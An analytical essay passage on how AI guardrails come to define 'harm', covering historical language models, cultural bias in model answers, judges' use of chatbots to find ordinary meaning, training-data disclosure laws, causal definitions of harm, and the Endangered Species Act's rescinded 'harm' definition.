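The cleanest way to learn what a corpus contributes would be to train the same model on different corpora and ask each version the same questions. Models trained on historical text come closest to this. A model trained only on text written up to 1913 learns from many defences of caning and from nothing that reflects the children's-rights movement or the modern meaning of "trauma".

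*History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth at the University of Zurich, describes bringing historians and machine-learning researchers together to work on such models. Their group's Ranke-4B family has versions whose training text stops at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. All have four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so a researcher could ask each whether a husband may beat his wife and see when the answers change. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters. Its developers released it on 27 April 2026, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026).

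The evidence so far on what trained models treat as harmful is suggestive but limited. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish published before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small model continued with a stock figure of the antisemitic press, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. A larger model wrote what looked like a demographic study, with invented and contradictory figures. Given a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", it wrote a birth notice.

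The Polish models had learned whom part of their society described as dangerous, and certain prompts elicited those descriptions. But each example is a single passage, and the first prompt named the subject, so the examples do not show how often such a model would treat a Jewish neighbour as a source of harm, or whether it would call an attack on him harmful. Recording the tavern-keeper story as a newspaper's claim would not be enough to make a Predictor treat it as false, because much of the other commentary in a corpus ending in 1917 would come from people who shared the prejudice.

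*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) asked for moral verdicts directly. Its researchers wrote about 420 questions and kept 12 that made sense in both 1930 and the present and contained no explicitly moral words. Participants then tried to predict how Talkie-1930 would complete each one with a verdict and a reason. This usefully tests modern readers' ideas of the past, but the researchers selected the target answers from many completions for being coherent, short and possible to guess, so they were not a random sample of the model's output. If half the completions for a question condemned an act and the rest excused it, the target answer could still show only one verdict.

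Even a random sample of the surviving text would describe that text, not the people of 1930. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that historical language models reproduce archives shaped by literacy, genre and preservation. It distinguishes between claims about texts, claims about public discussion, and claims about what a population believed, which need the most support. A 1913 model might reproduce what schoolmasters published about beating boys, but that is weak evidence of what farm labourers thought.

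A model's cutoff date can mislead too. Talkie-1930 learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930, but publishers produced more books late in that period. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, suggests this is one reason Talkie tends to sound too modern when it imitates the nineteenth century. A single model can therefore mix a Victorian conception of harm with one from the 1920s, and more of its training text probably reflects the later one.

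Teaching a historical model to answer questions may reintroduce modern influences. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how well several models predict text from before their cutoff, in bits per byte, where lower is better. Its own base model scored 1.235, and a version trained to follow instructions on model-generated examples scored nearly the same, at 1.227. A version tuned on LIMA, a small modern collection of questions and answers, scored 1.958. If modern examples can make a model that much worse at predicting period text, they could plausibly change its moral answers too. The Zurich group has tried to teach its models to converse without changing the judgments they learned from old text.

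An easier method is to ask a modern model to answer as someone from 1913, but this does not seem to work well. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave a modern model samples of period prose, and its output still did not match the period's style. After further training on old text, an automated judge could not distinguish the model's output from period prose, but human readers could. They tentatively conclude that simulating historical views reliably may require training on period text from the start.

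Together, these models make it very plausible that changing the corpus changes what a model treats as harmful. Measuring the size of the change would require models that differ only in their training text, many questions about harm, and answers not selected for clarity. The Zurich models could support such a study.

### What a model answers and what it can report

A model that gives one group's view by default may still be able to describe another's. Modern models, for example, can know a good deal about a past period without being able to write as its people did. In *Chronologic*, recent reasoning models scored above 90% at filling gaps in old passages and answering questions about the period, better than Talkie, a model trained only on old text. But the best model scored only 71.7% at writing a passage that might have appeared at the time, and Talkie beat GPT-4o on that task.

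The studies that made models' cultural bias well known mostly measured default answers. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared a GPT model's answers to the World Values Survey with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's, with a correlation of −0.70. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) found that five OpenAI models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

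Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as a person from a given country. For the newer models, this brought the answers closer to those of real people in 71% to 81% of the countries and territories studied. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, also found that naming a country moved a model's answers towards that country's, though the answers sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the question did not reliably have the same effect, which is consistent with Farid and colleagues' findings on moral dilemmas.

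Later work has confirmed that a gap remains between the ethics a model expresses and the norms it can infer. Farid and colleagues cite Ramezani and Xu (2025), who found this gap across 75 countries, with more serious limitations outside the West. They also cite Russo and colleagues (2026), who found that models reproduce human judgments more easily where people agree than where they are divided, and that models express a narrower range of values than people do.

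This helps a designer only if H names a standard, such as Swedish opinion, rather than just "harm". The guardrail can then use what a model knows about Sweden, even if the model's default answer is American.

Models can also learn about a group from outsiders rather than its members. *Large Language Models that Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared answers from 3,200 people with those of models asked to answer as members of various demographic groups. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to what outsiders think the group believes than to what its members said. The models also made members of a group sound too alike. One would expect this where outsiders write much of the text about a group. If journalists wrote most of a corpus's text about a small religious community, a model asked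 what the community considers harmful may confidently give the journalists' impression.

### Why survey questions can mislead

Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which can make a model seem to have opinions it lacks. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Qwen3-8B picked the same answer option on at least 94.9% of the questions before any post-training. That looks more like a bias toward one position in the list than a view about politics or religion.

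Shuffling the options removes the habit, but a model that answers at random can then seem to share a group's views. Suppose 80% of one group and 50% of another say that a smack is sometimes right. A model that picks yes or no at random will match the second group perfectly. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) found this pattern when they put questions from a US census survey to 43 models in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. With the options in random order, the models' answers were close to random, and they seemed to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. This casts doubt on Santurkar and colleagues' finding that base models resemble poorer Americans. The doubt applies less to their result for chatbots, since a model that gives one answer 99% of the time is not choosing at random.

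A forced choice can distort a chatbot's answers in other ways. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave different answers when they could write freely, and that small changes in wording could change the result. A model that picked "never justified" on a questionnaire about smacking may give a page of qualifications when someone asks about it in conversation. Neither kind of answer measures the forecast that a guardrail needs.

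Testing a model against surveys can also overstate how well it predicts other people's judgments. The results of the World Values Survey are public, so a model's training text may include the share of people in a country who approve of something, and the model may repeat that figure when prompted to answer as one of them. It may give the correct share of Swedes who oppose smacking but fail to predict how many would object to a father who grabs his daughter's arm, hard enough to hurt, as she steps off the kerb. A better test would use new cases and fresh judgments from people in the group, including those who disagree with its majority.

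## Whether a meaning learned from text can be reviewed and contested

Suppose a guardrail blocks advice on smacking for one parent but allows instructions for another on how to lock a child in her room for an afternoon. The first parent thinks the guardrail is biased against strict families, and a children's charity thinks the second reply is the harmful one. If a law had produced these results, both would know how to seek a change. Reviewing a rule requires something stable to inspect, reasons for the rule's content, someone answerable for it, a body that hears objections, and a way to change the rule when an objection succeeds.

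The English defence of "reasonable punishment" meets all five requirements. Section 58 of the Children Act 2004 lists the charges to which the defence does not apply, ministers gave Parliament their reasons, and courts hear the cases. Campaigners know whom to lobby, and in 2020 Wales's legislature voted to abolish the same defence there.

A learned meaning is stable in the sense that a company can freeze the trained model, which is a file of numbers, and keep it as fixed as the text of a statute. But nobody can tell where harm begins by reading those numbers, so a reviewer has to look at the model's answers, its explanations or its training corpus instead.

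### What there is to inspect

The most direct approach is to ask the model about particular cases, but the questions must be worded carefully. If the Predictor gives a low probability that a reply about smacking will lead to harm, it may be predicting that the parent will ignore the advice, or it may not count a smack as harm. A reviewer can better test what it counts as harm by asking for the probability of harm given that the parent has smacked the child once and left no mark.

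Even then, each answer covers one case. If twenty yes-or-no details could matter, such as whether the child is under five and whether the parent was angry, they can combine in about a million (2²⁰) ways. A thousand answers would cover about 0.1% of them, and many different definitions would fit all thousand. Common-law judges also work from a limited set of decided cases, but they state the grounds of each decision and must follow precedent, whereas a model's answer in one case doesn't bind it in the next.

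Bengio and colleagues say that when the Predictor reaches an answer by averaging over hidden statements, it can also return those statements as an explanation. These statements help determine the answer, whereas a chatbot's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Suppose the explanation includes the statements that a smack will hurt (probability 0.99) and that brief, deliberate pain harms a child (0.7). A critic can now see which statement to dispute. But the second statement is the disputed definition of harm again, and only the pattern of the corpus supports its probability. The statements are also a small sample, so another run may produce different ones.

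No page of the corpus contains the model's definition of harm. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out that it is nearly impossible to tell which training text a model draws on for a particular answer. Two companies with identical corpora could also end up with different meanings of "harm" because one chose a prior that penalised extra senses more heavily.

### What developers have to disclose

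An affected group would still most want to see the corpus, and two recent laws give the public some information about it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of this summary, which covers every stage of training, including post-training. Companies must name large public datasets and the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains. One stated aim is to help businesses that build on a model assess the diversity of its data.

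A religious community of 30,000 people might have a dozen small websites. If a large company's crawler visited as many domains as Common Crawl's did in June 2026, the company would list about 3.4 million of them and omit about 30 million, probably including the community's. Members who post on a big forum might find the forum on the list, but they wouldn't learn whether the filters had removed their own posts. The template does not require companies to disclose the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of text only as one of three very broad ranges. The European Commission recommends that companies tell rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain, but companies can decline.

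In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The duty to publish summaries had applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to publish them for older models.

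California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, is less specific. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that these include the sources, the collection dates and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material. None of the twelve topics covers which communities wrote the text.

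Elon Musk's company xAI objects even to this. It argues that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed. The advocacy group CAIDP, in its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), expected a ruling on the appeal later that year and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

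Some developers go further than either law requires and publish the whole corpus. Anyone can search FineWeb, for example, so researchers were able to count state-media pages from 136 countries, and the religious community could count pages from its own websites. It would then know roughly how much of the text was its own, but not how that text had affected the meaning of "harm" that a model learned.

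### A judge asks about "landscaping"

An American court case about a trampoline has already provided something like a public test of learned meanings. James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's garden and faced a lawsuit after a girl hurt herself on it. Whether his insurer had to pay seemed to depend on whether the work was "landscaping", a word his policy used but did not define. Losey (2024), in *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case*, reproduces the separate opinion that Judge Kevin Newsom wrote in the case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, in May 2024.

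Newsom had consulted several dictionaries without finding a clear test. If landscaping has to be natural, it excludes garden paths, and if it has to be decorative, it excludes regrading a lawn to keep water out of the basement. Photographs of the trampoline pit didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and the reply included paths, fences and work done for practical purposes. They also asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT said it could be, and Bard said it depended on how broadly one defined the word.

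Snell lost on other grounds, because he had said in his insurance application that he did not build playground equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy. But Newsom thought the experiment had been worthwhile. He argued that judges who look for ordinary meaning want to know how people talk, and that models learn from hundreds of billions of words, from novels to comment threads. He thought surveys would be too slow and expensive for most cases. Dictionaries are opaque too, he argued, and judges rarely explain why they preferred one definition to another, whereas he published his questions and the full replies. He took seriously the worry that models miss the usage of people without internet access, but answered that dictionaries also depend on what people have written down.

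That September, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked three models for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", ten times each. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024), a law firm's summary, says he again endorsed using models to complement other tools, not replace them.

### How the method held up

Newsom's openness made it easy for others to test the method, and the results were poor. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert put the trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. The answer was yes 68 times, "could be, but not in the traditional sense" 18 times, and "could be, under certain conditions" 14 times. The answers wavered more than they contradicted each other, since none was a flat no.

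Waldon and colleagues got contradictory answers from a model made by the French company Mistral. It classified the trampoline as a landscaping project, but when they added "If not, what would you call it?" to the question, the reply was that such work was not typically landscaping. They present this as a proof of concept, since it rests on single replies from one small model.

In a much larger test, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025, *Prompting from the bench*) gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways that should all have led to the same verdict, for instance by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes". The verdict stayed the same across all nine versions for only 9 of the 2,070 pairings of model and dispute. This is a severe standard, because one version contained a double negative that confuses people too. Most of the models were also small.

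GPT-4 did better, giving the same verdict in at least eight of the nine versions for 68 of the 138 disputes. With the best possible cut-off, its answers to the plainest version matched the majority of ordinary Americans 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint, and her policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water. GPT-4's output strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed.

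These models are old now, and newer ones are probably steadier. That would help with what *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) calls the reliability gap, but it would not close the epistemic gap, which is the question of whether the method measures the right thing. The paper compares the method to surveying breakfast-cereal buyers about the temperature of the sun, where even a careful survey would give the wrong kind of evidence. One reason to take this gap seriously, from Waldon and colleagues, is that post-training relies on artificial instructions and ratings of replies, neither of which is a record of how people ordinarily talk.

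### From "landscaping" to "harm"

Safety ratings probably distort a chatbot's use of "harm" more than its use of "landscaping", because the ratings are largely about harm. The Predictor would get no such ratings, so it should avoid this distortion. It should also be more consistent than a chatbot.

Users couldn't pick a favourable wording either, because the designers write H. But the designers themselves could try ten wordings, see which replies each one blocks, and keep the one whose results they like. Newsom recommends that judges report all the prompts they use and the range of results. The equivalent for a guardrail would be to publish the rejected wordings of H and the replies each would have blocked.

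Newsom also decided that he should have asked only for the general meaning of "landscaping". He thought models are best used like dictionaries, and that judges should apply the meaning to the facts. A guardrail instead applies "harm" to each case without stating a general meaning that anyone could dispute.

The reason for looking up ordinary usage is also weaker here. Snell and his insurer had agreed to a contract containing the word "landscaping", so it was fair to read the word as most people would. Parents who reject the majority's conception of harm have made no such agreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* warns that a model's answer about a legal word can present one evaluative conception as an empirical fact and omit rival readings. Bard's reply about the trampoline avoided this by giving both a broad and a narrow definition and calling the question a matter of opinion. But a guardrail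 can only release or withhold a reply, and a parent can't learn from either result that another reading exists.

Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, notes that judges in the District of Columbia discussed language models in *Ross v. United States*, where the court overturned a woman's conviction for leaving her dog in a hot car. A dissenting judge asked ChatGPT whether this was harmful. It said yes, and the judge took the answer as a sign that the danger is common knowledge. This question was much easier than the one a guardrail would face about smacking, because everyone agrees that heatstroke harms a dog. The judges disagreed about whether there was enough evidence that the dog had suffered.

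### Who answers for a learned meaning

Newsom signed his opinion, so critics knew whose reasoning to attack. It is harder to say who is responsible for a meaning learned from text. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of people make many of the consequential choices in AI development, including which data, labels and training objectives to use. The people whose writing supplies the data have little influence. Those who make the choices can be held responsible, but each of them chose a crawler, a filter or a prior, and could truthfully say that they never decided whether a smack is a harm.

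A legislature could make the company liable anyway, as product-liability law often does for defects that nobody intended. The company would then have to pay for bad results, but it still could only describe how the definition came about, not give a reason for it.

There is also no obvious body to hear objections. The EU's AI Office can check whether a company has filled in its training summary correctly and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the European Commission says the office will not check whether specific content went into a model. Checking the summaries also doesn't involve deciding what "harm" should mean.

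A new tribunal could do that job, but it would hear only from people who knew they had something to complain about. A parent who receives "no prediction" knows that the system withheld an answer, but a child whose parent received advice on smacking doesn't know that anyone made a decision about her. A charity would need the right to bring a case on her behalf and a way to find out about such replies.

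### Four ways to change the result

If the tribunal upheld an objection, it could order the company to change the training data. In the invented corpus of 1,000 statements about smacking, group B wrote 100 and would need 800 more to match group A. Somebody would have to pay people to write them, and the company would have to retrain the model, which can cost many millions of dollars for a leading model. The new text would also affect the model's answers on other subjects, since people who describe how they raise their children also mention school, religion and food.

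Adding testimony from people who have published little makes the corpus a better record, but deleting pages because they use "harm" in an unwelcome sense makes it worse. Bengio and colleagues' argument for accuracy requires data that nobody has curated adversarially, and an order to remove one side's writing would come close to adversarial curation.

Reweighting sources requires no new writing. The company could count each of group B's statements nine times to give the two groups equal weight. A tribunal could order this only if source labels showed which statements were group B's, and the company would still have to retrain the model. The new weights would also apply to everything else those sources wrote. If 95% of group A's statements about children's medicines are correct and 70% of group B's are, reweighting would lower the share of correct statements about those medicines in the mixture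 from 92.5% to 82.5%. The company could reweight only the statements about smacking, but then the model's assessment of caning, or of washing a child's mouth out with soap, might not change.

The designers could add a written clause without retraining anything, so that H reads "harm, including any pain that an adult deliberately inflicts on a child." A regulator could require the same wording from every company. But a nurse who vaccinates a toddler deliberately inflicts pain, so the guardrail might start to withhold answers about vaccination. A clause can also change how a model interprets the rest of H. In law, a list of examples can make anything it omits look excluded. A model trained on human writing may have learned to interpret lists the same way, so a clause about pain could make it less likely to count humiliation as harm. Designers who keep adding clauses to fix such problems will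 eventually have written a specification of harm.

Overriding a single decision takes the least work. The company's support staff could do it in minutes, and a court could order it. The parent would get the answer, but the next parent with the same question would still be refused. An override also comes too late for a reply that the guardrail should have blocked, because the parent has already read it. If staff don't record their reasons, they may treat similar families differently without noticing.

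### Unwritten understandings in court

A defender of learned meanings could answer that courts are less transparent than this comparison implies. Nobody can write down everything that "reasonable punishment" means, so judges and juries rely on habits and experience they can't fully describe. Newsom, for example, couldn't say why the trampoline pit didn't look like landscaping. Judges also often assert that a law has a plain meaning, but *Traditional and Computational Canons* is, by its own account, the first formal study of how closely such readings match those of ordinary and expert readers.

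An English case about physical punishment supports the defence. In 1994 a jury acquitted a man who had beaten his stepson with a garden cane, leaving bruises. The law allowed "reasonable chastisement", and English juries give no reasons, so the public never learned what the jurors took "reasonable" to mean. Their definition was harder to inspect than a trained model's because nobody could ask the same jury about a second case.

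But the boy challenged the law that had allowed the acquittal by taking the United Kingdom to the European Court of Human Rights. In a published judgment in 1998, the court ruled that English law had failed to protect him. In 2004 Parliament narrowed the defence so that it no longer applies to a charge of causing actual bodily harm. Other institutions supplied the reasons and the remedy, so nobody had to find out what the jurors had been thinking.

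A legislature could build similar institutions around a guardrail, but a model's stated reasons would be a poor substitute for a court's. Grimmelman and colleagues argue that judges' opinions have authority because they represent principled reasoning from legal sources to a conclusion, and a language model can write what looks like such reasoning without having used it to reach its conclusion. Judges may also invent their reasons afterwards, but an appeal court can reject a bad reason, and a judge who relies on a reason in one case has to apply it in the next or explain the difference.

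Waldon and colleagues suggest a more modest use for models, as debating partners that help judges find arguments they have overlooked. A tribunal on harm could use the Predictor this way, asking it which conceptions of harm people hold and how they defend them. The tribunal could then choose between those conceptions and publish its reasons. Its members would be answerable for that choice, and their rulings would gradually form a written definition.

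## What a written specification of harm opens to review

A tribunal could define harm case by case, but whoever writes a formal specification has to settle more in advance, because a verifier can't use an undefined term. Even a very small specification requires several decisions, and people can dispute each of them.

### Five decisions in one line

Suppose the designers of a parenting chatbot want its advice about smacking to injure few children. They might write

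r(reply) − r(silence) ≤ τ.

Here r(reply) is the share of children who, within a week, have an injury that needs medical treatment if the chatbot answers, r(silence) is the share if it doesn't, and τ is the largest increase the designers will accept. To write this line, the designers had to choose an outcome, the people to count, a baseline, a time horizon and a threshold.

In an invented example, 100,000 parents ask a chatbot about smacking, each about one child. If the chatbot does not answer, 100 of the children are injured within the week. If it answers, 120 are, an increase of 20 per 100,000. The advice passes because the threshold τ is 50 per 100,000. Each later row of the table changes one decision and keeps the other four.

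| Decision changed | Increase per 100,000 | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | Passes |
| Outcome: any pain an adult deliberately inflicts | 20,000 | 50 | Fails |
| People: only children under two | 300 | 50 | Fails |
| Baseline: advice to send the child to her room | 60 | 50 | Fails |
| Time horizon: one year | 100 | 50 | Fails |
| Threshold: 10 per 100,000 | 20 | 10 | Fails |

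Choosing which outcome to measure raises again the dispute about whether pain without injury is harm. The third row assumes that 5,000 of the children are under two and suffer 15 of the 20 extra injuries. Averaging over everyone hides the risk to these younger children, so the designers have to decide whether the fairly low risk to a large group may offset the risk to a small, vulnerable one.

Someone who thinks the company only has to avoid making things worse will naturally compare the reply with silence, while someone who thinks it owes parents the best advice available will compare the reply with that advice. A longer horizon includes habits that start with one smack, but forecasts get worse with distance, so a designer who cares about the child's adult life has to accept much less reliable ones. Few designers would describe the threshold τ this way, but any value above zero implies a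 number of injured children they would accept for the benefit of the answers.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set a threshold for each size of accident by stating how many accidents of that size it will accept in a year. Setting these thresholds requires a view on how small harms add up. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) recounts how Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and a founder of risk analysis, approached this problem. If each further day of disability harms a person more than the last, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. A specification that only adds up the days treats the two as equal.

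### Deaths per ton and deaths per worker

Even deaths, which are easy to define and count, can be measured in more than one way. *Trust, Emotion, Sex, Politics, and Science* (Slovic, 1999) gives an example from American coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell, while deaths per thousand miners rose slightly.

Both can happen because machines let each miner dig more coal. Say that 10,000 miners dig 10 million tons in a year and 10 of them die. Twenty years later, 4,000 miners dig 12 million tons and 6 die. Deaths per million tons have halved, from 1 to 0.5, and deaths per thousand miners have risen by half, from 1 to 1.5. (These round numbers are invented, and the change is larger than the real one.)

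Whether mining became safer depends on the reader's position. A government that needs a certain amount of coal cares about deaths per ton, while a union leader cares about members' chance of dying at work. Slovic added that counting deaths treats old and young victims alike, whereas counting lost years of life gives more weight to the young.

An AI company that reports a rate of harm has to choose a denominator. If it reports injuries per million replies, the figure can fall because the number of harmless questions grows, even while the risk rises for each child whose parent asks about smacking. A written specification has to name the denominator, so a children's charity can object to that choice.

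### Two formal definitions of harm

Some researchers have tried to define harm mathematically, so that designers would not need a new definition for every setting. Their definitions use structural causal models, in which an equation computes each variable from its causes and from unobserved background factors. To work out what would have happened under a different action, one keeps the background factors that fit what did happen, changes the action, and recomputes the rest.

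Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson used this method in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022). They compare the outcome y of an action a with the outcome y* that a default action ā would have produced for the same person in the same circumstances x:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}, summed over y*.

U measures how good an outcome is, and P is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given everything that happened. The "max" counts only losses, so one person's gain can't cancel another's harm.

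In an example like the one in their paper, half of all patients with a disease survive without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 also leaves 80% alive, but it kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, and half of those would have survived without treatment. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

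LawZero's release rule would not distinguish between the two treatments if H were the patient's death. Recommending either one lowers the risk of death from 50% to 20%, so Δ is zero and the system sends the answer. The designers could rewrite H as "the treatment kills someone who would have survived", but survival rates alone aren't enough to tell whether that happens.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), and Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, cite their work as a possible basis for specifications. In outline, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

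1. The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of well-being, d.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here. An action can be a cause even if the same outcome would have happened without it, as long as the outcome changes when one removes the action and keeps certain other facts as they actually were.

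The definitions disagree when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a chatbot explains how to smack a child, the parent follows the instructions, and the child is injured. If the chatbot had refused, the parent would have found the same instructions on a website and caused the same injury. On the counterfactual definition, with refusal as the default, the loss is zero, so the reply did no harm. On the causal definition, we hold fixed the fact that the parent never visited the website. Without the reply, the parent would then have had no instructions and the child would not have been injured, so the reply caused the injury and harmed the child.

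Each answer has some merit. The first fits a company's defense that refusing would have protected nobody. But if ten websites each carry the instructions, under that definition none of the ten did harm, which is hard to accept when a child has been hurt. One could repair the counterfactual formula by also holding the parent's other searches fixed, but someone must then decide which facts to hold fixed, which raises the original dispute again.

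Both definitions also need a default, d, that the mathematics does not supply. A parent who believes that a child is owed firm discipline could set d at the well-being of a disciplined child, and then advice against smacking could count as harmful. The formulas do help people locate their disagreement. The company and the charity can see that they accept the same facts about the injury and differ over whether the website matters.

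Reviewers who agree on a formula for harm still need to check the forecasts that go into it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that outsiders can't always work out from an AI system's behaviour how much harm its world model predicts. In one example, a medical system has learned the exact effects of two treatments, and doctors want to use it for patients who also take a blood-pressure drug. Two world models fit everything the doctors have observed. For the new patients, one predicts success rates of 80% and 20% for the two treatments, and the other predicts 40% and 80%, so the doctors can't tell which treatment the system will choose. Behaviour can sometimes rule out some choices, but here it rules out neither. Reviewers therefore need access to the world model as well as the definition of harm.

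### "Harm" in the Endangered Species Act

Americans have argued over one written definition of harm for half a century. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids people to "take" an endangered animal. Congress defined "take" with a list of ten verbs, including "harass", "harm", "hunt", "shoot" and "trap", and included attempts, but it did not define "harm". Shooting an owl is plainly taking it, but the word "harm" left open whether cutting down the forest it nests in also counts.

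In 1975, the Fish and Wildlife Service, a federal agency, included habitat damage in its definition of "harm". The Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026), the notice that ended the definition, traces its history. The agency first proposed to cover habitat damage under "harass", then moved it to "harm" in the final text with almost no explanation. The 1975 wording included significant environmental damage that injured or killed wildlife, or disrupted its breeding, feeding or sheltering.

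In 1981 the agency narrowed the definition because people could read the old one as banning habitat damage that injured no animal. The new definition of harm was "an act which actually kills or injures wildlife". Habitat damage could count only if it killed or injured animals by "significantly impairing essential behavioral patterns". The National Marine Fisheries Service adopted a similar definition in 1999, adding spawning, rearing and migrating to the list of behaviours.

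Landowners, logging companies and families who depended on the timber trade had meanwhile challenged the rule, which restricted logging where the northern spotted owl and the red-cockaded woodpecker lived. In *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld the rule's definition of "harm" by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, reasoned that the ordinary meaning of the word includes indirect injury. He also noted that in 1982 Congress had created permits for "incidental" taking, which would make little sense if the Act banned only deliberate attacks. The majority held that the definition was reasonable but did not decide whether the Act required it.

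Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, argued that the other nine verbs in the list describe things people do to particular animals on purpose, so "harm" should too. He added that Congress had dealt with habitat elsewhere in the Act, by restricting federal projects and letting the government buy land.

Scalia's view became government policy three decades later. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and in April 2025 the two agencies proposed to delete their definitions. They allowed 30 days for comments and received about 358,000. They refused requests for more time and for public hearings, which the law did not require.

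The Federal Register notice sets out the main objections and the agencies' replies:

- Some commenters asked the agencies to keep the first sentence, about acts that actually kill or injure wildlife, since even Scalia's dissent had not questioned it. The agencies replied that keeping part of the rule would cause confusion.
- Businesses that restore habitat for developers said that people had spent about $483 million relying on the old definition and that the proposal had put off another $300 million. The agencies called this income "regulatory rents" from an unlawful rule, and gave it little or no weight.
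- Tribal communities said that weaker protection would threaten the salmon they depend on for food, income and culture. The agencies acknowledged the concern but described the change as a legal correction.
- Others wanted guidance on what "harm" would now mean. The agencies said they would review each situation.

The deletion took effect on 14 September 2026 and left existing permits in place. On the same day, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service told staff in a memo that injuring an animal, however seriously, is not a "take" without a direct intention to harm it, as described in *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition* (Fortozo, 2026). Under that reading, a landowner who cuts down a tree for timber would apparently not "take" the chicks nesting in it, though state law may still protect them.

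Conservation groups sued on the day the notice appeared. In their complaint, published by the Center for Biological Diversity (2026), they argue that the old rule kept projects from accidentally driving species to extinction while still giving developers a way to proceed. Environmental groups and Native American tribes soon had at least four federal cases under way, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. In September, 21 attorneys general also sued, claiming that the deletion contradicts the Act, its legislative history and court precedents (SeafoodSource, *States sue Trump administration over weakening of ESA “harm” definition*). Seth Barsky, a lawyer quoted by Bracewell (2026), called it "certainly unusual" to base a rule on a dissent.

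On 7 October the Department of Justice asked judges in California and South Carolina to decide four of the cases quickly and without a trial. Those requests were still pending when Fortozo reported on them in mid-October.

### What the text let people do

Because the definition was in writing, each side could attack or defend a particular part of it. The agency fixed one clause in 1981. The loggers challenged the inclusion of habitat damage without having to dispute that shooting an owl harms it. Scalia's dissent recorded his reasons, and officials who agreed with him could use them 31 years later. States could also write similar rules. Commenters named New Mexico and Oregon as states whose definitions of "take" or "harm" cover habitat, and deleting the federal definition does not repeal those.

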